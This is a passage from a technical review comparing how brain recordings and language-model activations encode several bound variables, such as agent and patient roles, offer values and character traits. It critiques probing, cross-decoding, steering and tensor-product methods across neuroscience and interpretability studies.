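For each set of classes, Huang and colleagues found the directions in the activity that best separated them. They then kept only the activity along those directions and used it to decode the other set. In their simulations, accuracy in the other subspace was at chance when the two subspaces shared no dimensions, as high as in the decoder's own subspace when they shared all eight, and in between when they shared some. In the recordings, accuracy was in between from about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared, so they conclude that the subspaces partly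 overlap.

The lower accuracy in the other subspace is good evidence that the subspaces are not identical. The above-chance accuracy is harder to interpret because colours and words came in fixed pairs, such as red with blue, so each ink colour appeared with only two of the four words. A signal that carried only the ink colour would narrow the eight word classes to four and allow an accuracy of at least 25%, against a nominal chance level of 12.5%.

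Huang and colleagues checked which features the subspaces shared. The pairing and the identity of the colour or word contributed to the overlap in both directions. They found no significant contribution from the feature people had to learn, which was whether a colour mostly matched or mostly mismatched its word. The overlap may therefore reflect the stimuli more than the learned associations.

### Leaving one constituent out

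A nested comparison fits one encoding model with both variables and another with one removed, then measures how much worse the smaller model predicts held-out activity. This loss is the removed variable's unique contribution. It is a good test of whether a region responds to that variable, but the total loss is unrelated to the angle between the two variables' codes.

The two-unit examples from the start show why. Suppose the agent and patient vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Removing the patient then costs each unit a variance equal to the square of its entry in the patient pattern:

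| Agent pattern | Patient pattern | Loss in unit 1 | Loss in unit 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The total is the squared length of the patient pattern, which is the same for both codes, so the losses in single units are more informative. In the second code, unit 1 loses accuracy when either variable is removed, so the code can't be disjoint. Nested models applied to each unit can therefore test for shared units without measuring an angle. But if the variables are correlated, the remaining variable can partly make up for the missing one, and the loss understates what the unit encodes.

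Anderson, Lalor and colleagues (2018) used a related method in *Multiple Regions of a Cortical Network Commonly Encode the Meaning of Words*. Fourteen people read 240 short sentences in a scanner. The researchers described each content word by 65 ratings, such as how strongly people associate it with a colour or a social situation, and each sentence by the average of its words' ratings. They fitted a regression from the ratings to each voxel's activity, then inverted it to reconstruct a sentence's ratings from the activity in a region. For each pair of held-out sentences, they checked whether the reconstructions matched the right sentences better than the wrong ones, which would happen half the time by chance.

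They then removed one grammatical element at a time, such as the subject, verb or object, from the sentence descriptions and repeated the matching. Removing any of the six elements significantly lowered accuracy in two regions of the left temporal lobe, the superior temporal sulcus and the middle temporal gyrus. All 22 regions analyzed were sensitive to at least two elements. In another check, limited to the 98 sentences with a subject, verb and object, any one of these three alone was enough for above-chance matching in every region.

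This is good evidence that many regions respond to words from several positions in a sentence. It is a less direct test than a nested comparison, because Anderson and colleagues left the element out of the descriptions only at the matching stage and did not refit the regression without it.

The model also can't show whether a word has a different pattern in each position, because it averages the words and so gives "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" the same description. Anderson and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a region encodes grammar. Meaning and position were also confounded in their sentences, since the grammatical subjects were often people in social roles and the phrases at the end often described places. The researchers tried combining the words in ways that took account of grammar, but decoding got worse.

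### Which value belongs to which offer

Of the studies here, *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) most closely relates angles to a problem the brain has to solve. It examines choices between gambles, where a monkey with a good offer on the left and a poor one on the right needs to know which value belongs to which side. The paper begins by proving that one kind of code can't provide this information.

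Suppose each offer adds one pattern for its position and another for its value, and the value patterns are the same on both sides. A high offer on the left and a low one on the right produce

[left + high] + [right + low]

Swapping the values produces

[left + low] + [right + high]

These sums are identical, so no decoder can distinguish the two situations. This is the same problem as with the duck and the capybara. It remains even if the value patterns depend nonlinearly on value, as long as they don't depend on position.

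"Additive" has a narrower meaning in this proof than in the mixed-pattern model, where the dog has a different pattern in each role. In the same way, a code can keep the offers apart if each combination of position and value adds something of its own, c(position, value). The difference between the two situations is then

c(left, high) + c(right, low) − c(left, low) − c(right, high)

A decoder can tell them apart if this difference is large enough compared with the noise.

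The code does not have to be orthogonal. As with Smolensky's roles, a linear decoder can recover both values unless their directions are parallel. With noise of variance σ² in each dimension, the total error variance of the two recovered values is

2σ² / sin²θ

A cosine of 0.6 makes this about 56% larger than at right angles. The earlier formula for probe accuracy contains the same factor of sin θ.

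Johnston and colleagues tested for position-specific value patterns in recordings of 929 neurons from six macaques, in five brain regions associated with reward. The monkeys saw two gambles, one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen, and chose one by looking at it. The researchers used regression to estimate how each neuron's response depended on value, side and the interaction between them. With the sides coded as +1 and −1, adding the interaction coefficient to the value coefficient gives the neuron's response to value on one side, and subtracting it gives the response on the other. The responses of all the neurons to value on the left form one pattern, and their responses to value on the right form another. Without an interaction, the two patterns would be identical.

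In all five regions, the correlation between the left and right patterns was significantly below a noise ceiling, the value expected if the two patterns were identical apart from noise. It was also significantly above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex. Johnston and colleagues call such patterns semi-orthogonal. The result for the posterior cingulate depends on the analysis, because the first version of the study, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Fine, Johnston and colleagues, 2022), found correlations above zero in all five regions.

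The ceiling in the 2023 analysis is probably too high. Johnston and colleagues refitted the regression to 1,000 random resamples of the trials, then correlated the left patterns from different resamples, and likewise the right patterns. Estimates from resamples of the same trials share many errors, so they correlate more strongly than estimates from separate trials would. If the original estimate has a reliability of 0.5, two resamples correlate at about 0.67, but identical left and right patterns would correlate at only about 0.33. If there is no signal, the ceiling is about 0.5 and the correlation between left and right is about zero, the same result an orthogonal code would give.

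A second analysis provides better evidence. Johnston and colleagues reduced value to high and low, which gives four average activity vectors, one for each combination of value and side. If the value patterns were the same on both sides, these four points would form a parallelogram. The researchers measured the distances between them with a cross-validated method that avoids the upward bias of noise. They then divided the distances into a linear part, d_L, which comes from a common value pattern, and a nonlinear part, d_N, which measures departures from the parallelogram. In their model, the cosine between the two value patterns is

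d_L² / (d_L² + d_N²)

The nonlinear part was significant in four of the five regions, which supports the evidence for position-specific patterns there. It was not significant in the ventral striatum, even though the correlation there had been below the ceiling. A ceiling set too high would produce this kind of disagreement.

### Binding against generalization

More orthogonal patterns make it easier to keep the offers apart, but Johnston and colleagues suggest that overlap lets the brain reuse what it has learned. A decoder that has learned to distinguish high from low value on the left will also work on the right if the two value patterns are similar.

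Their model makes the trade-off exact. With one high and one low offer, the chance that noise makes a decoder swap the values is

Φ(−d_N / (√2 σ))

Without errors in estimating the averages, a decoder trained on one side makes errors on the other at a rate of

Φ(−d_L² / (2σ √(d_L² + d_N²)))

Suppose high and low value are four noise standard deviations apart on each side. The two error rates then depend on the cosine as follows:

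| Cosine between value patterns | Values swapped | Errors on the untrained side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 31% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 50% |

A stronger signal relaxes the trade-off. If high and low are eight standard deviations apart, both error rates are about 0.2% or less at a cosine of 0.75. How well a code keeps two offers apart therefore depends on the strength of the signal as well as the cosine.

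When the researchers trained a decoder on one side and tested it on the other, its error rates closely matched the model's predictions. The swapping rates are only predictions from the fitted distances, and they were better than chance in every region except the ventral striatum. The posterior cingulate seemed better suited to keeping the offers apart and the ventral striatum to generalization, with the other three regions in between.

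The comparison between the two sides uses one offer at a time, but the binding problem arises when the brain has to hold both. Johnston and colleagues therefore also compared the value pattern of the remembered first offer with that of the second offer while the second was on the screen. The correlation was below the ceiling and not significantly different from zero in any region, and they conclude that the two patterns are orthogonal. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, which weakens this evidence. In the ventral striatum they couldn't decode the remembered value, so the angle can't be inferred from a correlation near zero there.

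The link to behaviour is also uncertain. In an intermediate version of the study, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) reported that the monkeys made poor choices more often in sessions where the value patterns overlapped more. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.21, and were significant in the delay after an offer but not while the offer was on the screen.

In the later version, Johnston and colleagues instead trained a decoder to tell which side had the better offer, using only trials on which the monkey chose well. The decoder did worse on trials with poor choices in the orbitofrontal cortex (p = .04) and the posterior cingulate (p < .001), but not in the third region tested. They interpret this as a sign that the values had been swapped. But in the training trials, the better side was always the side the monkey was about to look at, so the decoder could have learned to detect the planned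 eye movement. That would also make it do worse on trials with poor choices, because the monkey was about to look at the side with the worse offer.

### Reward and risk

Value patterns for two positions are easy to compare because high and low mean the same thing in both, but patterns for two different variables are harder to compare. In *Temporally organized representations of reward and risk in the human brain*, Man, Cockburn and colleagues (2024) recorded from 428 electrode contacts inside the brains of 10 people with epilepsy. The patients guessed whether the second of two playing cards would be higher or lower than the first. After the second card, they could compare the outcome with what they had expected (the difference is the reward prediction error) and the size of that surprise with how uncertain the outcome had been (the difference is the risk prediction error).

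Before decoding a variable, the researchers used regression to remove the effects of the other variables from the activity at each contact. This reduces interference, as does adding the known patient to a mixed-pattern prediction, but it does not make the patterns orthogonal. Two variables can be uncorrelated across trials and still affect the same contacts in the same way.

Man and colleagues tested for overlap by cross-decoding and by correlating the decoders' weights. They report that in the anterior insula, a region deep in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes, decoders trained on one kind of error generalized to the other. This suggests that the patterns for the two kinds of error overlap there, but it doesn't establish the angle between them.

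A null result from either test would be weak evidence for separate codes. Overlapping patterns can have uncorrelated decoder weights, as in the earlier two-unit example, and noise in the weights also pushes their correlation toward zero. Cross-decoding could fail because the signal is weak or because the two variables have no natural correspondence, since a large win and a large loss can both be more surprising than expected. A null result would be convincing only if both variables were easy to decode in the same region and the test was sensitive enough to rule out a sizeable overlap. Even then, it would apply only to the contacts in that region, which the researchers pooled across patients and whose placement depended on medical need.

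### Choosing a test

The best measure of how much two codes overlap is the cosine between jointly fitted patterns from separate halves of the data, corrected for reliability and reported with its uncertainty. A claim of orthogonality needs an upper limit on that cosine, and a non-significant difference from zero doesn't provide one.

Cross-decoding tests whether something learned in one condition carries over to another. Nested encoding models test whether both variables affect the same region or, when applied one unit at a time, the same units. The cross-validated distance between the activity for two assignments is the most direct measure of whether a code can keep them apart, as when it must represent which offer is better or who chased whom. The mixed-pattern comparison instead measures how much a particular decoder improves when it is given the other variable.

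## Language models: several entities and roles in one activation

Language models have two advantages over brains for studying overlapping codes. Researchers can record every unit in a layer, and the same text always produces the same activity, so no measurement noise pulls the estimated cosines towards zero. A model reading a story has to keep track of several characters. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether the activity at a single point in the text carries information about more than one of them.

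### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or calm, through the character's behaviour. One character, for example, breathes in time with distant waves and collects smooth stones from riverbeds.

They recorded the activity in layer 45 of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model, at the full stop of every sentence, which gave 32 activity vectors per prompt. From each vector, a probe had to predict the trait of every character described so far. By the last description, it was predicting eight traits from a single vector.

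Their multi-slot probe contains several linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share. For activity h, slot k gives each trait a score:

zₖ = Wₖh

There is also a router for each character, numbered by order of appearance. The router for character e uses the same activity to decide how much weight each slot should get:

αₑ = softmax(Rₑh)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The probe then averages the slots' scores using these shares, and another softmax turns the result into a probability for each trait:

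Pₑ = softmax(Σₖ αₑₖzₖ)

Bogdan and Lindsey trained the slots and routers together on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. They didn't assign any slot to a particular character. With four slots, one came to specialise in the character being described (the current entity) and another in the previous character (the prior entity). The other two had less clear functions and mostly dealt with earlier characters.

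The table gives the accuracy over all characters and positions for Qwen3-32B and two other models:

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

More slots made little difference. With seven, accuracy for Qwen3-32B was 58.2%.

### What the second slot adds

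A one-slot probe necessarily performs poorly. Every router gives that slot a share of 1, so the probe predicts the same trait for every character at a given full stop. It can't predict both the current and the previous character's traits correctly unless they are the same.

A rough calculation accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy from one slot to two. Of the probe's predictions, 22% concern the current character, 19% the previous one and 58% someone earlier. If traits are assigned independently, a probe that always names the current character's trait will be right about 27% of the time, including cases where another character happens to share that trait. A probe that also identifies the previous character perfectly and guesses for the rest will be right about 46% of the time. The reported accuracies are 29.7% with one slot and 47.0% with two.

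The second slot can help only if "brave" has different patterns for the current and the previous character. Otherwise a calm character followed by a brave one would give the same sum as the reverse. The jump in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the patterns differ, but it doesn't show by how much.

Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a separate linear probe for each combination of character and position, 144 in all, with an overall accuracy of 50.3%. Like the multi-slot probe, these probes did best on the current character, the previous character and the first character in the prompt. Probes that each decode one character and ignore the others can therefore find several characters in the same activity.

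The multi-slot probe is probably more accurate at least partly because it has more data, as Bogdan and Lindsey suggest. Each separate probe learns from one position in each prompt, whereas a slot for the previous character can learn from 28. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the characters' patterns interfere. Unlike a mixed-pattern model, the multi-slot probe also doesn't predict the activity and isn't given the other characters' traits.

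### Are the two codes orthogonal?

Bogdan and Lindsey describe the current-entity and prior-entity slots as largely orthogonal because their weights have a correlation of only .11. They also compared how the traits relate to one another within each slot, by calculating the similarity between the weights for every pair of traits, such as brave and calm, and correlating one slot's similarities with the other's. This correlation was .34. It would be 1 if one slot's weights were a rotated copy of the other's.

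These numbers are computed from probe weights, which also depend on everything else that varies in the activity, so they don't give the angle between the patterns. Random error in the fitted weights would also lower both correlations. A correlation between the slots presumably compares each trait only with itself, but an orthogonal code would also require the pattern for a calm current character to be orthogonal to the pattern for a brave previous one, and likewise for every other combination of traits.

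Another part of the same study contains vectors better suited to this question. Using 1,000 shorter prompts, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the activity at each trait word and calculated two averages for every trait x:

v_curr(x) = average activity where the current character has trait x

v_prior(x) = average activity where the previous character has trait x

Because the traits were assigned at random, the other characters' traits almost cancel in these averages. If m is the overall mean, subtracting it leaves a pattern for each trait. An additive model would then predict the activity for a current character with trait x and a previous one with trait y as

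h ≈ m + [v_curr(x) − m] + [v_prior(y) − m]

This would correspond much more closely to the mixed-pattern model than the multi-slot probe does. Its R² would show how well the patterns add, and the cosines between patterns from separate halves of the prompts would measure their overlap. It would be best to record at the full stop, because at the word "cool" the current character's pattern also includes the model's response to the word itself, which could distort the angle.

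### Decodable but not used

Bogdan and Lindsey used these averages to change the model's activity, a technique called steering. They gave the model lists in which no neighbouring characters had opposite traits and asked whether any did. At the word "cool" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they subtracted a tenth of the pattern for a tall previous character and added a tenth of the pattern for an uncool one. This made the model more likely to report opposite traits, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely.

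Other experiments used patching, which replaces the activity at chosen words with activity from a different prompt. One patch changed the activity at Bob's words so that it no longer indicated that Alice came before him. When the question was "Who came after Alice?", this shifted the model's answer away from Bob and towards the character who followed Alice in the other prompt.

Direct questions gave different results:

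| Question | Does changing the information about the previous character affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | yes |
| Is anyone tall? | almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | no |

For the last two questions, changing the activity at Alice's own words did affect the answer. So the model seems to look up Alice's height where the text describes her, even though a probe could also find it in the activity for Bob. The positive results for the first two questions make it unlikely that the interventions at Bob's words were too weak.

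The different patterns may explain this. If attention (the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier words) searches for the pattern of a tall current character, it will find Alice's words but not Bob's. This could keep the model from confusing the two patterns and describing Bob as tall. But the experiments don't test this explanation, and it doesn't require the patterns to be exactly orthogonal.

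Many models also have trouble when one word has to be linked to two people. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. When asked what each person prepared or consumed, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Most models answered almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable on the combined sentences, but these results don't show whether the two models store both facts at the word "food" or spread them over several words.

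### Agents and patients

The characters in these lists have traits but do nothing to one another. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for agent and patient roles in four older models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon.

Their first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". They compared the activity for each sentence with the activity for its passive version ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), which describes the same event, and for a version with the roles reversed ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the activity for the original sentence was more similar to that for the reversed version than to that for the passive version. People rated the passive version as more similar to the original.

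This shows that sentence structure has a larger effect on the activity than roles do, but not that roles have no effect. Under the additive model, exchanging the roles changes the activity by

a(author) + p(lawyer) − a(lawyer) − p(author)

This change is small if each noun has similar patterns in the two roles, or if the patterns for the two nouns are similar. A small change can still be easy to decode if little else varies in the same direction.

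The second experiment therefore used a trained classifier. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences, each combining 12 constructions with two role assignments. One sentence might be "The man gave the woman the milk," and another "It was the milk that the woman gave to the man." For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted one activity vector from the other, then trained a linear classifier on the differences to predict whether the roles were the same or reversed. Its accuracy on constructions left out of training was mostly below 60%, against a chance level of 50%.

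However, this classifier could miss even a perfectly clear role signal. Suppose the activity contains r when the man is the giver and −r when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's activity from the other's leaves a role signal of 0 if the roles match, and either 2r or −2r if they are reversed. The reversed pairs lie on both sides of the matching pairs, so no single boundary can separate them.

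The best boundary in this example would classify 75% of cases correctly, getting only one of the two reversed groups wrong. But the classifier was a support vector machine, whose training also penalises how far each error falls on the wrong side. If the two reversed groups are equally common, the penalty is lowest when the classifier doesn't use r, which leaves its accuracy at chance. Concatenating the two activity vectors, which Denning and colleagues also tried, has the same problem. A linear probe trained to identify whether the man or the woman was the giver would be right every time.

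The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the activity lacks role information. Denning and colleagues found clearer evidence of roles in BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The best of its 144 attention heads reached 79%. This shows that BERT can distinguish the roles, but attention weights are not part of the activity vector, so they provide little evidence about whether the agent and patient patterns overlap.

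### Separating roles from word order

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, decoded the role itself. They used sets of four sentences that cross a noun's role with its position:

| | Doctor comes first | Doctor comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is the agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
| Doctor is the patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

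Neither word order nor voice alone identifies the doctor's role, because each word order and each voice occurs equally often with both roles. A linear probe would also fail if the activity contained only the sum of a word-order pattern and a voice pattern. The probe needs the activity to include a pattern for the combination of the two.

The main experiment used three pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, in 2,400 sentences. The probes read the activity at the end of each sentence. When Dawlah and colleagues trained and tested them on the same pair of nouns, they identified the role almost perfectly:

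| Activity used | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Everything except J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

J-space is the part of a model's activity that can be reconstructed from a few directions associated with output words. Other researchers had proposed using it to read which concepts are active in a model, and Dawlah and colleagues tested whether it also records roles, using 16 directions for each sentence. Such a small space gives a probe less information than the full activity does, so they compared J-space with a random subspace of the same size. The probe did slightly worse on J-space, which suggests that J-space carries no special information about roles.

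They also tried a quadratic probe, which can use products of pairs of units. If a model binds a noun to its role by multiplying two vectors, as in Smolensky's tensor products, a probe may also need multiplication to read the role without knowing the noun. But at the noun itself, the quadratic probe reached only 52% in J-space for Qwen3.6-27B and 45% for Gemma-3-12B, and it did better in a random subspace.

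The near-perfect results for the full activity do not extend to new pairs of nouns. A probe trained on two pairs and tested on the third scored only 28% at the end of the sentence. The additive model can explain part of this failure. Exchanging the roles of the doctor and the nurse changes the activity by

[a(doctor) − p(doctor)] − [a(nurse) − p(nurse)]

Whatever the agent role adds equally to every noun appears in both brackets and cancels. The rest is specific to these two nouns, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained on teachers and students to detect it. That would explain accuracy near 50%, but the observed accuracy was 28%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to the way they set up the probes, because it occurred with every part of the activity they tried.

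At the noun itself, probes did transfer to new pairs, with accuracies of 59% to 64% for the full activity. Even a perfect probe would reach only about 75%, because the models process text from left to right. In about half of the sentences, the doctor comes before the verb, so the activity at that noun can't yet reflect the doctor's role. The transfer is modest evidence that different nouns share a component of the agent pattern.

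Experiments on J-space also show that information can matter to a model's answer even when a probe for that answer fails. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at the noun. Accuracy on questions such as "Who treated someone?" fell from 99% to 74%, although the model could still answer other questions about the two people. Removing ten random directions caused almost no damage specific to these questions. The J-space directions may carry information about the noun that later layers need to connect it to its role. Dawlah and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect in the other two models.

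### Modelling sentences as sums

Instead of decoding one role at a time, researchers can predict the activity for a whole sentence, as Lalisse and Smolensky did for brain images. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) introduced a method for doing this with recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. The method learns a vector f for each filler and a vector r for each role, and approximates the activity as

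h ≈ W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The sum runs over all the filler-role pairs in the input. The matrix W converts the result to the network's units, and b is a constant. Each noun-role pair in the input therefore contributes a pattern, W(f ⊗ r), and the model adds these patterns.

McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) applied the method to seven large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They started with sentences such as "the spy helped the poet", recorded the activity at the full stop, and trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from it. When they gave this network the additive model's predictions instead of the real activity, it still reconstructed the sentences perfectly for all seven language models.

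Perfect reconstruction does not mean that the predicted activity matches the real activity exactly. It means that the differences don't affect what the reconstruction network reads. A more direct measure comes from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, who calculated how much of the variation in the activity the sum explains. Their sentences combined 77 occupations and five verbs in every possible way, as in "the actor will see the chef", for a total of 29,645. These included sentences with the same noun twice, so subjects and objects were fully crossed. On held-out sentences, the additive model had these R² values:

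| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |

The sum therefore explains most of the variation but leaves 26% to 36% unexplained, depending on the model. In a brain scan, much of that remainder could be measurement noise. A language model's activity has no such noise, so if Zhang and McCoy's fit was close to the best additive model, most of the remainder must depend on particular combinations of words. Additivity is a useful approximation here, as it is for some brain regions, but the interactions are substantial.

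In these sentences, the subject is always the agent and always comes first, so the fitted patterns could represent grammar, meaning or word order. McCoy and colleagues used more complex sentences, including passives, to separate some of these possibilities. Roles based on a word's position predicted the activity at the full stop substantially better than roles based on its grammatical function. This is consistent with Denning and colleagues' finding that similarity depends more on a sentence's structure than on who did what. It is also compatible with Dawlah and colleagues' near-perfect decoding of roles, because a signal can be easy to decode while explaining little of the total variation.

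McCoy and colleagues also tested whether a noun's patterns in different roles are related. They fitted the additive model without some combinations, such as a certain noun as the subject, and then used it to predict the activity for those combinations. In almost every network they studied, the predictions were much better than they could have been if each combination had an unrelated pattern. Lalisse and Smolensky's model can't predict omitted combinations, because it estimates each combination separately.

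To test whether a language model uses these patterns, McCoy and colleagues edited them in GPT-OSS-20B. In "the economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pattern for "polite" as a description of the object and added the pattern for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model usually behaved as if it had read "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, in tasks that also included arithmetic, logic and computer code, the edits produced the intended change 90% of the time on average. These edits changed the activity at many words and in every layer, so they don't show that the structure is present at any single word and layer.

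### Joint models and separate probes

A joint model can describe how variables relate without decoding them more accurately than separate probes do. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives an example using OthelloGPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Separate linear probes for the 64 squares decode with 99% accuracy, from the network's activity, whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's.

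Lee and colleagues trained a joint probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each of the three states, then combines them. It matched the separate probes' 99% accuracy with only 58% as many parameters. It can use fewer parameters because the separate probes have a common structure, which comparing accuracies alone would not reveal.

Zhang and McCoy found a similar relationship for sentences. They calculated linear probes from their additive model instead of training them. For EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces one vector per sentence, the calculated probe identified the subject 100% of the time and the trained probe 99.8%. For ModernBERT, another such model, the calculated probe was right 90% of the time and the trained probe 99%.

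This calculation doesn't require orthogonal patterns. As in Smolensky's original theory, linearly independent role vectors are enough for exact readout when W can be inverted. W can stretch and rotate the space, so the angle between the learned role vectors can differ from the angle between the codes. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to calculate the complete patterns, W(f ⊗ r), for the nouns as subjects and as objects, subtract each role's average pattern, and find the cosines between the results.
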